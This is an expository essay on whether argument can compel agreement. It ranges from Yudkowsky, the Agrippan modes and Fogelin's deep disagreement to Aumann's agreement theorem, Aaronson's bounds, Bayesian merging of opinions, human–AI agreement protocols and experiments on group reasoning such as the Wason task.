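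The other argument describes how to build a mind that rejects an argument another mind accepts. Yudkowsky imagines a mind whose assent consists in a certain transistor putting out +3 volts. A second mind is nearly identical, but has a trapdoor under the transistor. At the crucial moment, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts. No law of physics forbids this, and no argument can stop him. Yudkowsky infers that whether an argument compels agreement depends on the mind that processes it.

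A builder could change the mind more deeply, creating a mechanical Tortoise that never used the conclusion for anything. This would answer the objection that the altered mind had really been convinced and the grey man only stopped it from showing this.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is therefore probably right, but it implies less than it may seem to. The grey man is an equally good objection to a proof that two and two make four, so if his existence made moral claims a matter of opinion, it would do the same to arithmetic. Yudkowsky instead concludes that what makes an argument valid or reasonable cannot be its power to convince every possible mind, or a mind with no assumptions. A mind stripped of everything, including the probabilities it assigned before seeing any evidence, could no more reason than a rock could.

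Even if some possible minds would refuse a conclusion, the people we are likely to meet may not. Yudkowsky grants that some arguments might compel every neurologically intact human being. People have similar brains and spend years learning to reason from one another, so they are far from a random sample of possible minds. Predicting that a particular person will resist a particular argument requires knowing something about that person.

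The existence of such minds matters more to someone who is building one. Yudkowsky was arguing against the hope that any sufficiently intelligent AI is bound to discover good values, so nobody needs to program them in. His argument shows that intelligence alone does not guarantee this, but not how often AI developers would end up with a mind that refuses. Systems that learn from human writing are also not a random sample of possible minds.

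### Regress, assumption and circle

The Tortoise accepts the premises but not the step to the conclusion, whereas ancient sceptics challenged the premises. Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, lists five "modes", or patterns of argument, that lead people to suspend judgement. According to Vasiliadis (2024), Sextus credits them only to "the later Sceptics", while another ancient writer, Diogenes Laertius, names their author as Agrippa, about whom almost nothing else survives.

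Three of the modes concern attempts to prove a claim. Suppose a sceptic had asked Socrates to prove that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. Socrates could give a reason, but the sceptic would ask for a reason for that, and so on forever. He could stop somewhere and ask the sceptic to grant the point. Or one of his reasons could depend on the claim he set out to prove, which would make his argument circular.

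Sextus explains well why it does not help to stop and assume something. If one person may assume something without proof, an opponent has as much right to assume the opposite. And if assumptions can prove anything, one could assume the conclusion directly instead of arguing for it. *Agrippan Pyrrhonism and the Challenge of Disagreement* points out that the modes work together, because none of them can bring about suspension of judgement alone. Each mode blocks an escape that another leaves open.

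The two remaining modes are that people disagree and that things appear differently to different observers. Disagreement is essential to the sceptic's case, because the opposite assumption is a problem only if somebody is prepared to make it. Sextus therefore has to claim that every matter is in dispute. He asks what could decide such a dispute without itself being open to dispute, a puzzle philosophers call the problem of the criterion.

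But people don't dispute everything. Socrates and the boy in the *Meno* both accept that four fours are sixteen, and this is enough for them to agree about the square. They would still agree even if a sceptic complained that they had proved nothing, since neither could defend arithmetic without using more arithmetic. The modes seriously threaten anyone who claims to have proved something without assuming anything, but they are only a mild threat to people who want to settle a disagreement and already share premises. Those premises may still be false.

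### Deep disagreement

The American philosopher Robert Fogelin thought that people cannot argue unless they have enough in common. *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) gives an ordinary example, in which a man says he is taking a certain road so that he can pick up the fish last. Somebody tells him to go to the supermarket last, so that the ice cream won't melt. He objects that the traffic that way is horrible at this time of day, and is reminded that it is Saturday. They can argue because they know the same roads and both want fresh fish and frozen ice cream, though neither needs to say so. People also need shared ways of settling disagreements. Two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more triples last year can check the record book.

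Fogelin says that argument between people who lack this common ground is impossible, not just unsuccessful. He distinguishes such a "deep" disagreement from pig-headedness. A pig-headed person refuses reasons whose force he would recognize if he had less at stake. By this standard the Tortoise is pig-headed, since he uses the inference himself when it suits him. In a deep disagreement, both sides may be honest, careful and consistent.

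Fogelin's examples are abortion and racial quotas. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate can agree about when a fetus has a heartbeat, and that human life is sacred, and still disagree about the moral status of the fetus. Opponents of quotas object that they burden individuals who never gained from discrimination and benefit others who never suffered from it. Defenders answer that white people as a group wronged black people as a group, and that the debt is between the groups. Both sides can accept the same history and statistics, but they differ over whether groups can have moral claims at all, and Fogelin admits he sees no way to decide this.

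Fogelin's examples of deep disagreement may not be as deep as he thinks. He remarks in a note that, in his experience, everyone sees some force in the arguments against quotas that appeal to individual rights. If so, the defenders of quotas share at least part of their opponents' framework, and the two sides can argue from what they share. Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, agrees with Fogelin that some disagreements may defy rational resolution, but thinks one could concern a single proposition instead of a whole system of beliefs. Such a disagreement would be narrower but no easier to resolve.

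Larry Wright separates Fogelin's claim that argument cannot resolve some disputes from his stronger claim that nothing rational can. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, denies the stronger claim. His reply, which Henderson (2020) examines, is that two people who find that neither has the better case can rationally end their dispute by both suspending judgement. They would then agree in a sense, much as Sextus hoped. But a legislature that has to vote on an abortion law cannot suspend judgement for long.

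### Arguments and goals

Fogelin wrote mainly about clashes of belief, but he added that different preferences can also produce deep disagreements. For example, the warning that ice cream will melt is a reason to buy it last only for someone who wants it frozen. A man who likes it melted can accept that it will melt, agree that anyone who wants it frozen should buy it last, and still buy it first without making a mistake in logic.

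An argument can sometimes derive one goal from another, but it cannot supply a goal to start from. If the man wants to please his children and they hate melted ice cream, he has a reason to keep it frozen after all. This works only because he already wants to please them. Otherwise, one would have to find something else he cared about, and might fail. Yudkowsky's warning about AI is an example, since a machine could follow every step of an argument about what would be good for people without caring about them.

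Some philosophers think there are facts about what is worth wanting, so a person who wants the wrong things is as mistaken as one who gets a sum wrong. They may be right, but to persuade that person they would still need premises he accepts. Even if he came to agree that he ought to care about something, he might not start caring.

Arguments about values can still change minds. People's goals often conflict with one another and often rest on beliefs that may be false. Someone who supports a harsh punishment because he thinks it deters crime may change his mind on learning that it does not. Argument is much less likely to persuade someone who wants the punishment for its own sake and has no other goals that conflict with it.

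### An ideal debate before neutral listeners

As Schmidtz explains, Nozick joked about arguments that kill anyone who refuses the conclusion because he wanted philosophers to stop trying to force beliefs on people. He imagined a book that would guide readers gently, let each go only as far as they were ready to, and not try to convince everybody. This is an attractive way to write philosophy, but it does not help people who have to settle something between them, since two readers could finish such a book further apart than when they began.

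The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen doubted that any argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion could convert a determined opponent, however rational. He still wanted a standard by which arguments succeed or fail, but one that didn't require defeating an opponent. In *The Problem of Evil* (2005), he therefore imagines a debate about God before an audience of agnostics. One debater, Atheist, argues that a good and all-powerful God would not allow the evil we see in the world. The other, Theist, tries to stop her from convincing the agnostics. Neither cares whether the other will accept a premise, only whether the audience will.

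By this test, an argument succeeds if its proponent could use it to persuade the audience despite the best objections an ideal opponent could raise. Hu lists the conditions in *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* Everyone has the highest possible intelligence and is intellectually honest. They have unlimited time and patience, a quiet room, a blackboard and enough chalk. The audience wants to know the answer and favours neither side.

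This is a much easier test than converting an opponent, yet van Inwagen thinks that no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion passes it. McGrath and Kelly (2017), in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, describe his evidence as the kind of disagreement found among philosophers. Fischer and Tognazzini (2007), in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, find his view puzzling because he had rejected stricter tests as too demanding, and nothing passes his own test either. They suggest counting an argument as a success if it makes the agnostics more inclined to accept its conclusion, even if they remain agnostics.

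Much depends on how sure the listeners have to be. Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, complains that van Inwagen never settles this, though van Inwagen often compares the audience to a criminal jury, which must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. But a criminal jury needs to be that sure partly because it is deciding whether to punish someone. Hanna would require only enough evidence for the listeners to know the conclusion if it is true, and he thinks it could be enough to show that the conclusion is more likely true than not. Some philosophical arguments might well meet that standard.

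McGrath and Kelly raise a different objection to van Inwagen's test. Perfectly rational listeners would already have drawn every obvious conclusion from what they know, so none of them would be agnostic about the conclusion of a short, valid argument from well-known facts. With no agnostics to convert, the argument would fail the test, although it is as good as an argument can be. Hu replies that even a perfect logician may know two facts without ever having considered them together. This seems right, and it is close to Carroll's point, since a person can have all the premises without yet having inferred anything from them.

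Van Inwagen's agnostics are a kind of arbiter, but they have to be persuaded and cannot bind anybody. They are also imaginary, so Atheist and Theist cannot ask them who won. And they can be wrong. Hu points out that van Inwagen draws them from a particular time and culture and that they share its common beliefs. He grants that an argument that space is infinite might have convinced such an audience in the eighteenth century and might fail to convince one today.

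## When exchanging opinions must end in agreement

Van Inwagen doubted that any argument about a serious philosophical question could bring even a room of ideal listeners to agree. Robert Aumann, an Israeli-American mathematician, proved a theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that seems to suggest otherwise. It concerns two people who reason perfectly about probabilities and began with the same opinions, but have since learned different things. If each knows how confident the other now is in some claim, knows that the other knows this, and so on, they must be equally confident, even if neither knows the other's reasons.

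In *Rational Dialogues*, the economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall coming across the paper as students in the summer of 1977. Neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe it. Even the title seemed to them to contradict the conclusion.

### Bayes' rule

A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before some piece of evidence comes in, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule states how to get from one to the other. For a claim H and evidence E,

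P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The posterior, on the left, equals the probability of seeing the evidence if H is true, times the prior, divided by the overall probability of seeing the evidence.

For example, suppose a coin lands on its favoured side 90% of the time, and Alice thinks it equally likely to favour heads or tails. It lands heads. The probability of heads was 0.9 if the coin favours heads and 0.1 if it favours tails, so for Alice it was 0.5 overall. Her posterior probability that the coin favours heads is 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 90%.

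Aumann starts with a list of every way the world might be, calls each one a state, and gives it a prior probability. People learn by ruling states out. They then scale up the probabilities of the remaining states until they add up to 1, as Bayes' rule requires. A partition describes what a person can learn by dividing the states into groups that do not overlap. The person finds out which group contains the true state, but not which state in that group is the true one.

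### Aumann's theorem

Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Two dinner guests may each have noticed that their host is drunk without knowing whether the other has. If he falls off his chair in front of them both, his drunkenness becomes common knowledge.

Aumann's theorem has four assumptions.

- Alice and Bob have the same prior.
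- Each has learned which group of their own partition contains the true state, and has updated by Bayes' rule.
- The prior and both partitions are common knowledge.
- Alice's posterior for some event is common knowledge, and so is Bob's.

It follows that the two posteriors are equal.

The proof resembles an argument about a school where every pupil belongs to one class and one sports team. If a third of the pupils in every class are left-handed, then a third of the school is left-handed. It is then impossible for half of the pupils in every team to be left-handed, because that would make half of the school left-handed.

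For Alice and Bob, let M be the smallest set of states that contains the true one and doesn't split any group in either person's partition. A fact is common knowledge between them exactly when it holds in every state in M. Pawlowitsch (2020), in *Further Topics in Statistics*, divides the rest of the proof into three steps.

1. If it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior is *p*, she would have the posterior *p* in every one of her groups inside M. Otherwise, at some level of "Bob knows that Alice knows", somebody could not rule out a different number.
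2. The probability of the event within M is an average of its probabilities in those groups. Since they all equal *p*, the average is *p*.
3. By the same reasoning, if Bob's posterior is *q*, the probability of the event within M is *q*. With a shared prior, the event has only one probability within M, so *p* equals *q*.

Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four further assumptions that the proof uses but Aumann's one-sentence statement of the theorem leaves out. For instance, Alice and Bob must commonly know which prior they share and that both update on it by Bayes' rule. So besides being rational, each must be sure that both are rational and that the other is sure of this too. If Alice suspects that Bob, like Carroll's Tortoise, refuses to draw conclusions from what he knows, she can infer much less about what he has seen from his opinion.

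### Reaching agreement by announcing estimates

Aumann's theorem does not explain how two people could come to have common knowledge of their opinions. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that they can do so by telling each other their estimates, updating, and repeating this for long enough.

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, works through an example in which two people announce their estimates at the same time. The example is easier to follow if they take turns. There are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, and Alice and Bob each estimate the probability that the true state is 3 or 4. The true state is 1. Alice knows only which of the groups {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state, and Bob knows only which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it. Alice therefore knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3,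 so her estimate is 1/3. Bob knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so his is 1/2.

1. Alice announces 1/3. She would have given the same estimate if her group had been {4,5,6}, but if it had been {7,8,9} she would have announced 0. It is now common knowledge that the state is not 7, 8 or 9.
2. Bob announces 1/2. If the state had been 5 or 6, he would have announced 0, so that rules out 5 and 6.
3. Alice announces 1/3 again. If her group had been {4,5,6}, only 4 would have remained, and she would have announced 1. That rules out 4.
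4. Bob now has only 1, 2 and 3 left, so he announces 1/3, and they agree.

Bob already knew that Alice would first say 1/3, and Alice already knew that Bob would reply 1/2. But Bob thought the state might be 4. In that case, Alice would not have known what he was going to say, and his reply would have told her that the state was 4. When she repeats her estimate instead of announcing that she is certain, he learns that the state is not 4. Socrates promised Callicles that going over the same questions again would convince him, but didn't explain why it should. Alice's repetition informs Bob because he knows what she would have said if the state were 4.

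Bob adopts Alice's estimate and she keeps hers, so this is not a compromise. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong contrasts this kind of reasoning with haggling. Each person treats the other's opinion as evidence about what the other has seen, and has no reason to compromise.

According to Liang, the process takes fewer steps than the total number of groups in the two partitions, which is six in this example. With larger partitions, it can take a long time. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting estimates many times, then suddenly agree.

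In a 2023 paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that almost any finite exchange of estimates could begin a rational one. Two people might both say 25% several times in a row and then both jump to 75%. Someone could even be 99.9999% sure of one thing and, at their next turn, 99.9999% sure of the opposite. The only restriction is that when one person claims absolute certainty, the other must agree immediately. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis suggest that Plato may have understood something like this, because he has people such as Protagoras move further from Socrates's answer before they accept it.

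They find the result comforting in a time of polarized debate, since people who seem to be talking past each other might be perfectly rational. The result also makes the theory hard to test, because a transcript of two people's estimates can hardly ever show that they were reasoning badly.

### Agreement that leaves knowledge unused

In the nine-state example, Alice and Bob lose nothing by exchanging only estimates. If they had told each other everything they knew, they would have narrowed the state down to 1, 2 or 3 and reached the same estimate of 1/3.

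Two people can exchange opinions and agree without learning what the other knows. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin and look only at their own. Whatever they see, each gives a probability of 1/2 that the coins match. They learn nothing from each other's announcements, because both would have said 1/2 in any case. They agree from the start, and this is common knowledge, so they satisfy Aumann's theorem. But if Alice told Bob that her coin landed heads, he would know whether the coins match.

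Who speaks first can also affect what they agree on. Pawlowitsch gives an example, adapted from Polemarchakis, with eleven equally likely states, *a* to *k*. The true state is *a*, and the event in question consists of *a*, *b*, *i*, *j* and *k*. Alice's groups are {*a,b,c,d,e,f*} and {*g,h,i,j,k*}. Bob's are {*a,b,g,h*}, {*c,d,i,j*} and {*e,f,k*}.

If Alice begins, she announces 1/3, which rules out her other group. Bob is left with *a* and *b*, so he becomes certain, correctly, that the event happened. If Bob begins, he announces 1/2, which rules out only *e*, *f* and *k*. Alice is then left with *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and also announces 1/2. She would have announced the same number had she been in her other group, so Bob learns nothing from it, and they both stay at 1/2.

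Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that such cases are rare, in the sense that almost any small change to the probabilities eliminates them. The LessWrong review illustrates this with dice. If Alice and Bob each roll a fair die, both give a probability of 1/6 to having rolled the same number, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's announcement. But suppose the six faces of each die have probabilities of 16.4%, 16.5%, 16.6%, 16.7%, 16.8% and 17%. Someone who rolls a six will now announce 17%, and the other can work out which face came up.

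This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the estimate reveals the roll only if people calculate and report it precisely. If they rounded to the nearest whole percentage, five of the six faces would give 17%. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, a post on the same forum, points out that each person must know the other's partition exactly, and that one mistake can ruin the whole chain of inferences. Telling each other what they had seen would be much easier than exchanging estimates.

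People can also agree too early. In another of the review's examples, Abigail and Benjamin want to know which side a coin favours. The coin is the same kind as before, and it is tossed twice. Each of them sees one toss, chosen at random, without knowing which one the other saw. Both see heads and put the probability that the coin favours heads at 90%. They already agree, but when Abigail announces her 90%, Benjamin realizes that she also saw heads, possibly on a different toss, and raises his estimate to about 94%. If they told each other which toss they had seen, they would instead settle on 90% if it was the same toss, or about 99% if the coin had landed heads twice.

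In *Agreeing to agree*, Lehrer and Samet studied when two people's information allows them to have common knowledge that they share an opinion about an event. This is possible only if, in some circumstances, it is common knowledge that neither can tell whether the event happened, as with the two coins. Such agreement may therefore reflect only shared ignorance.

### How much talk agreement takes

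The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that honest, rational people who exchange estimates could come close to agreement surprisingly quickly. He had suspected that such people can go on disagreeing because the exchange, even if it has to end eventually, might take too long to be practical.

In Aaronson's model, Alice and Bob take turns announcing their estimates of a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability. He proves that, however much each of them knows, 1/(δε²) messages are enough to give a probability of at least 1 − δ that their estimates are within ε of each other. For a 75% chance of being within 0.25 of each other, 64 messages are enough. For a 90% chance of being within 0.1, they need at most 1,000.

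The proof uses the average square of each person's estimate, weighting each state by its prior probability. After Alice announces her estimate, Bob combines what it reveals with what he already knew, and the average square of his new estimate exceeds that of hers by exactly the average squared difference between the two. As long as they have at least a δ chance of differing by more than ε, each message therefore raises the average square by more than δε². But no estimate is greater than 1, so the average square cannot be either, and they can continue to disagree this much for at most 1/(δε²) messages.

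An exact estimate might have infinitely many decimal places, so exchanging exact estimates wouldn't show that people need to say little. Aaronson therefore also considers a version in which they say only "high", "low" or "medium", depending on how their estimates compare with that of an imaginary listener who hears the conversation but has no private information. His proof for this version gives an upper bound of 3,072/(δε²) messages, or about 200,000 for the easier of the two targets, though he did not try to reduce the constant.

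Computing the opinions is harder than communicating them. If describing the world takes *n* yes-or-no facts, there are 2ⁿ possible states, and nobody can go through them all when *n* is 10,000. Aaronson shows that people with limited computing power could imitate the exchange so well that even a referee with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the difference. The time this takes does not depend on *n*, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that expression equals 262,144 even for the easier target. He acknowledges that the procedure is impractical.

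The people in this model are also very unlike ordinary arguers. Aaronson imagines Bob saying there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will arrive by 2050, and Alice replying that she thinks it is 90%. In real life, she might hope to get him up to 10% or 15%, but in the model she should expect him to move to 90% on average. He will have his own information as well as whatever he learns from her estimate, so if she expected him to end up lower, she should lower her own estimate now.

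Aaronson's guarantee concerns agreement, and he states that whether the agreed estimate fits reality does not matter for his purposes. Alice and Bob calculate the probability that they will agree from their own prior. If that prior is badly wrong, the true state may be one they considered extremely unlikely, and the bound does not guarantee that they will agree in that state.

### Different priors

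Two people with a common prior already agree on how to weigh any evidence either of them might see, so they can disagree only because they have seen different things. A common prior is a strong assumption, and much of the criticism of Aumann's theorem has focused on it.

Suppose Carol watches Alice's coin land heads. Alice started with a probability of 50% that it favours heads, and moved to 90%. Carol thinks such coins usually favour tails, so she started at 10% and, by Bayes' rule, moves to 50%. They have seen the same toss, neither has made a mistake, and they can tell each other all this without getting any closer. Bayes' rule determines how they update their priors, but not which priors they start with. Sextus's sceptic would call a prior one more assumption, and say that an opponent has as much right to a different one.

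Aaronson replies by asking what made people's priors differ. It might have been their careers, their friends or their kindergarten teachers. But then they had the same prior before that influence, and what look like different priors are posteriors based on different experiences. If we trace the differences back far enough, we reach their genes. Aaronson asks how much confidence people should have in an opinion if they know that different genes would have given them the opposite one.

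This is a good reason to be modest, but it doesn't produce a common prior. An embryo has no opinions about quantum computers, so going back to conception doesn't uncover a prior that two people once shared. And Carol might admit that her prior is arbitrary and still not know how far to move towards Alice's, which is arbitrary too. She would need an opinion about whose prior was more likely to be right, and Alice might not share it.

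People can sometimes reach agreement with less than a common prior. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) gives an example with four states, in which one person is initially certain that the state is *a* or *b*, and the other that it is *c* or *d*. Each also has a view about what to believe if this certainty is mistaken. When the state is *a*, both end up giving it a probability of 1/2, and are commonly certain that they do. It is enough that they divide the probability between *a* and *b* in the same way, even though they began by disagreeing completely about which pair the state was in. *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology* (2026) obtains an agreement theorem without assuming a list of underlying states, an assumption that is questionable in quantum physics.

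### Shared evidence and what it means

If Alice and Carol keep watching the coin, their different priors soon stop mattering. Each head multiplies both women's odds that the coin favours heads by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After nine heads and one tail, both women's odds are about 43 million times what they were at the start. Carol's odds are still a ninth of Alice's, but both women are practically certain that the coin favours heads.

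David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Two people watch the same endless series of observations and update by Bayes' rule. If they initially give zero probability to exactly the same events, both can be certain that the difference between their predictions about the rest of the series will approach zero.

The condition about zero matters because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, and zero times anything is zero. If Carol had been completely certain that the coin favoured tails, no number of heads would have changed her mind. The theorem also puts no limit on how long opinions take to merge, and it covers only predictions about what people will observe. Two people could make identical predictions about their future perceptions and still disagree about whether outside objects cause them, which was Hume's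 example of a question that experience cannot settle.

Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz exploited a similar gap in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016). In the standard theory, people know how likely each observation would be if a given claim were true. The paper showed that people who are even slightly unsure of these likelihoods may disagree substantially after seeing an infinite amount of shared evidence.

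Suppose Alice and Bob read an endless series of reports on whether a drug works. Both start with a 50% probability that it does, and both are almost sure that each report has a 70% chance of being right. They therefore expect about 70% of the reports to be favourable if the drug works, and about 30% if it doesn't. In the long run, 60% are favourable. Either the drug works and the reports are right only 60% of the time, or it doesn't work and they are right only 40% of the time.

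Alice and Bob had both thought these possibilities very unlikely. Suppose Alice had given the first a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the second 1 in 10,000, while Bob had done the reverse. Alice will end up about 91% sure that the drug works, and Bob about 91% sure that it does not. The result would be the same if all these probabilities had been a thousand times smaller, because only the ratio between the two that each person assigned matters. Further reports will not bring them closer to agreement, since both already expect 60% of them to be favourable. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem still holds, because Alice and Bob agree completely about the reports and disagree only about the drug.

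Acemoglu and his co-authors found that small doubts do not always have this effect. It depends on how quickly the probability people give to other accuracies falls with distance from the one they expected. If it falls fast enough, everyone ends up choosing the explanation that requires the smaller surprise, which in the example is that the drug works. But it would be odd for two people to know this about each other when they cannot agree on how reliable the reports are.

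An appendix to *Learning under Diverse World Views* reaches a similarly discouraging conclusion about priors. Even if everyone has a correct description of how the world works, letting their priors differ leaves few restrictions on where their opinions end up as they get more information.

### Weaker demands and their costs

Perfect Bayesian reasoning is unrealistic for both people and machines, so some recent work replaces it with a less demanding standard. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina et al., 2024) uses calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain.

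In their set-up, a person and an AI model consider a long series of cases, such as patients, and exchange predictions about each one until they roughly agree. They find out afterwards what happened. Each has to be calibrated even among only the cases in which the other made a particular prediction. Suppose the model often predicts an 80% chance of recovery, a doctor replies with 40%, and both keep to their numbers. The share of those patients who recover can't be close to both numbers, so at least one of the two is not calibrated. Collina and colleagues use this requirement to recover Aaronson's result about quick agreement without a common prior. The person can also reply with the action that seems best instead of a number.

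The outcomes largely take the place of Aumann's common prior. They are an arbiter outside the conversation, and they correct both parties' habits over many cases. The method is therefore promising for medical forecasts, but it would not help the two sides in Fogelin's abortion example, because no outcome would ever show them which side was right.

Two people can agree without being accurate, meaning close to the estimate they would reach by pooling everything they know. This can happen with the two coins because each is useless without the other. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) assumes the opposite, roughly that a piece of information is worth less to people who already know more. Under this condition, any method that makes Alice and Bob agree closely enough also makes them accurate. To get within ε, they need at most on the order of 1/ε³ bits. They will also stay fairly close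 afterwards, whereas in general two people can nearly agree for a long time and then disagree sharply after the next message.

The condition may not help with the problems where people need it most. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies two people who tell each other which action they expect to be best until they agree, and a third person then takes that action. The paper proves that the condition holds only in problems that people could solve with a fixed number of bits anyway. In harder problems, agreement guarantees a share of the best possible payoff that shrinks exponentially with the amount of communication the problem requires. The two people may therefore honestly agree on an action that is far worse than one they could have found together.

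Agreement is also harder to reach when there are more things to agree about. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) considers people and AI systems that have to agree on what the AI systems should aim for. Nayebi criticizes an earlier approach, in which a machine learns a person's goals by cooperating with them, for assuming a common prior. In Nayebi's own model, the people and machines must approximately agree on a number of objectives. The communication they need grows with the number of objectives and participants, however rational they are and however much computing power they have. Nayebi concludes that trying to encode all human values is hopeless and that people should settle on a smaller set of priorities, though they would then have to agree on which values to leave out.

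## Experiments on argument without a judge

Theorems such as Aumann's concern people who reason perfectly, but psychologists and AI researchers have watched ordinary people and language models argue without a judge. In many of these experiments the researchers already know the answer, so they can check whether the arguers agree and whether the answer they agree on is correct.

### Four cards

Much of the research on groups uses a puzzle by the English psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards on a table show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Somebody claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The task is to decide which cards one has to turn over to find out whether this is true.

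Most people choose E and 4, or only E. The right answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule doesn't say what has to be behind an even number.

Only 10% to 20% of people solve the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, on their own. When David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) had people discuss it in small groups, 70% to 80% got it right, as Trouche, Sander and Mercier recount in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). If 15% of people can solve the puzzle alone, only about 56% of random groups of five will include one of them. Groups did better than that, so even if a person who had solved it always persuaded everyone else, some groups probably worked out the answer together.

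In six studies, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to solve Wason's puzzle and to estimate how well individuals and discussion groups would do (*Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*). Laypeople, managers and even psychologists who study reasoning all underestimated the groups' performance.

### Argument or confidence?

Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested whether a group adopts the right answer because the person who has it explains it well or just because she sounds surest.

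Trouche and colleagues first tested arguments without a speaker present. Forty-two students in Paris solved three short problems, including a well-known one in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the student has to find the price of the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. After answering, each student read a printed argument given by someone in an earlier group. Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for the right one, while students with the right answer never switched in the 35 cases where they read an argument for a wrong one. Confidence cannot explain the difference, because the printed arguments carried no tone of voice and the researchers had picked ones without phrases such as "it's obvious".

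The next problem was harder. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer incorrectly that nobody can tell without knowing whether Linda is married.

Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 switched after reading an argument for the right one, and 62 of those could then explain it correctly. None of the 19 people who had solved the problem switched. People who had been most confident in the wrong answer gave it up at least as often as those who had been least confident.

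People might have been responding to how the argument sounded. To test this, Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person. Nobody can answer that without knowing whether Linda is married, so the argument that had worked before is now invalid. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly accepted it. This is good evidence that people were following the logic.

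Finally, students in Neuchâtel worked on the original version of the problem alone and then in groups of three to five. Trouche and colleagues analysed 22 groups. The share of students with the right answer rose from 22% alone to 63% after discussion. In 11 groups, at least one student had started with the right answer and a correct explanation, and all 11 groups adopted that answer. In five of these groups, a single student won over the others, who had all started with the same wrong answer. The most confident student was sometimes wrong, but never won over anyone who was right. Three more groups found the right answer even though none of their members had it at the start.

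One group rejected the right answer even though one of its members had it. The students argued that a widower, or someone in a civil union, might be neither married nor unmarried. Trouche and colleagues reasonably left the group out of their count because the students had clearly understood the problem. But the case shows that a clever group can find a reason to reject an argument even in a puzzle designed to have one answer.

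### When truth wins

Psychologists say that "truth wins" when a group adopts the right answer even if only one member has it at first. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) proposed that this happens when members can demonstrate the answer to one another, which requires four things. The members must share a system of ideas, such as arithmetic, in which the problem has an answer. They must have enough information to work it out. Those who are wrong must be able to recognize the right answer, and whoever is right must have the ability, motivation and time to show them.

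Socrates and the boy in the *Meno* meet all these conditions. The two sides in Fogelin's abortion example do not meet the first, because they share no system that determines the moral status of a fetus.

People who discuss a problem do not always agree on the right answer, even in mathematics. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found a similar effect, and noticed that people who alone had the right answer often kept quiet if they were unsure of it.

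Trouche and colleagues reply that some people get multiple-choice questions right by luck. People who guessed can't explain their answer, so they lack the ability that Laughlin and Ellis require. This may account for some of the conflict between the results. Trouche and colleagues also admit that they chose problems on which argument was most likely to matter. Their experiments therefore show that people can judge an argument on its merits, but not how often they do so in ordinary life.

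People also seem to need to hear the argument. In Aumann's theorem, two perfect reasoners can reach agreement by exchanging only their opinions. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, gave large groups a reasoning problem with a surprising answer. The answer spread when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other what they had written. Someone who thinks it obvious that the ball costs 10 cents will see a neighbour's "5 cents" as a mistake, whereas a perfect reasoner would ask what the neighbour must have noticed.

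### When groups move further apart

Most disputes outside the laboratory have no answer that one side can demonstrate to the other. When the members of a group already lean the same way on such a question, discussing it often makes them lean further in that direction, an effect psychologists call group polarization.

In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups, each from a single city, discussed a global warming treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the people from Boulder were more liberal than before and the people from Colorado Springs more conservative. Members of the same group also agreed with each other more.

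Argument had worked very well at producing agreement within each group. But the two cities ended up further apart, so on any of these questions that has a right answer, at least one city had probably moved away from it. Locke's rulers would have produced much the same pattern by each forcing his subjects to adopt the religion of his own court.
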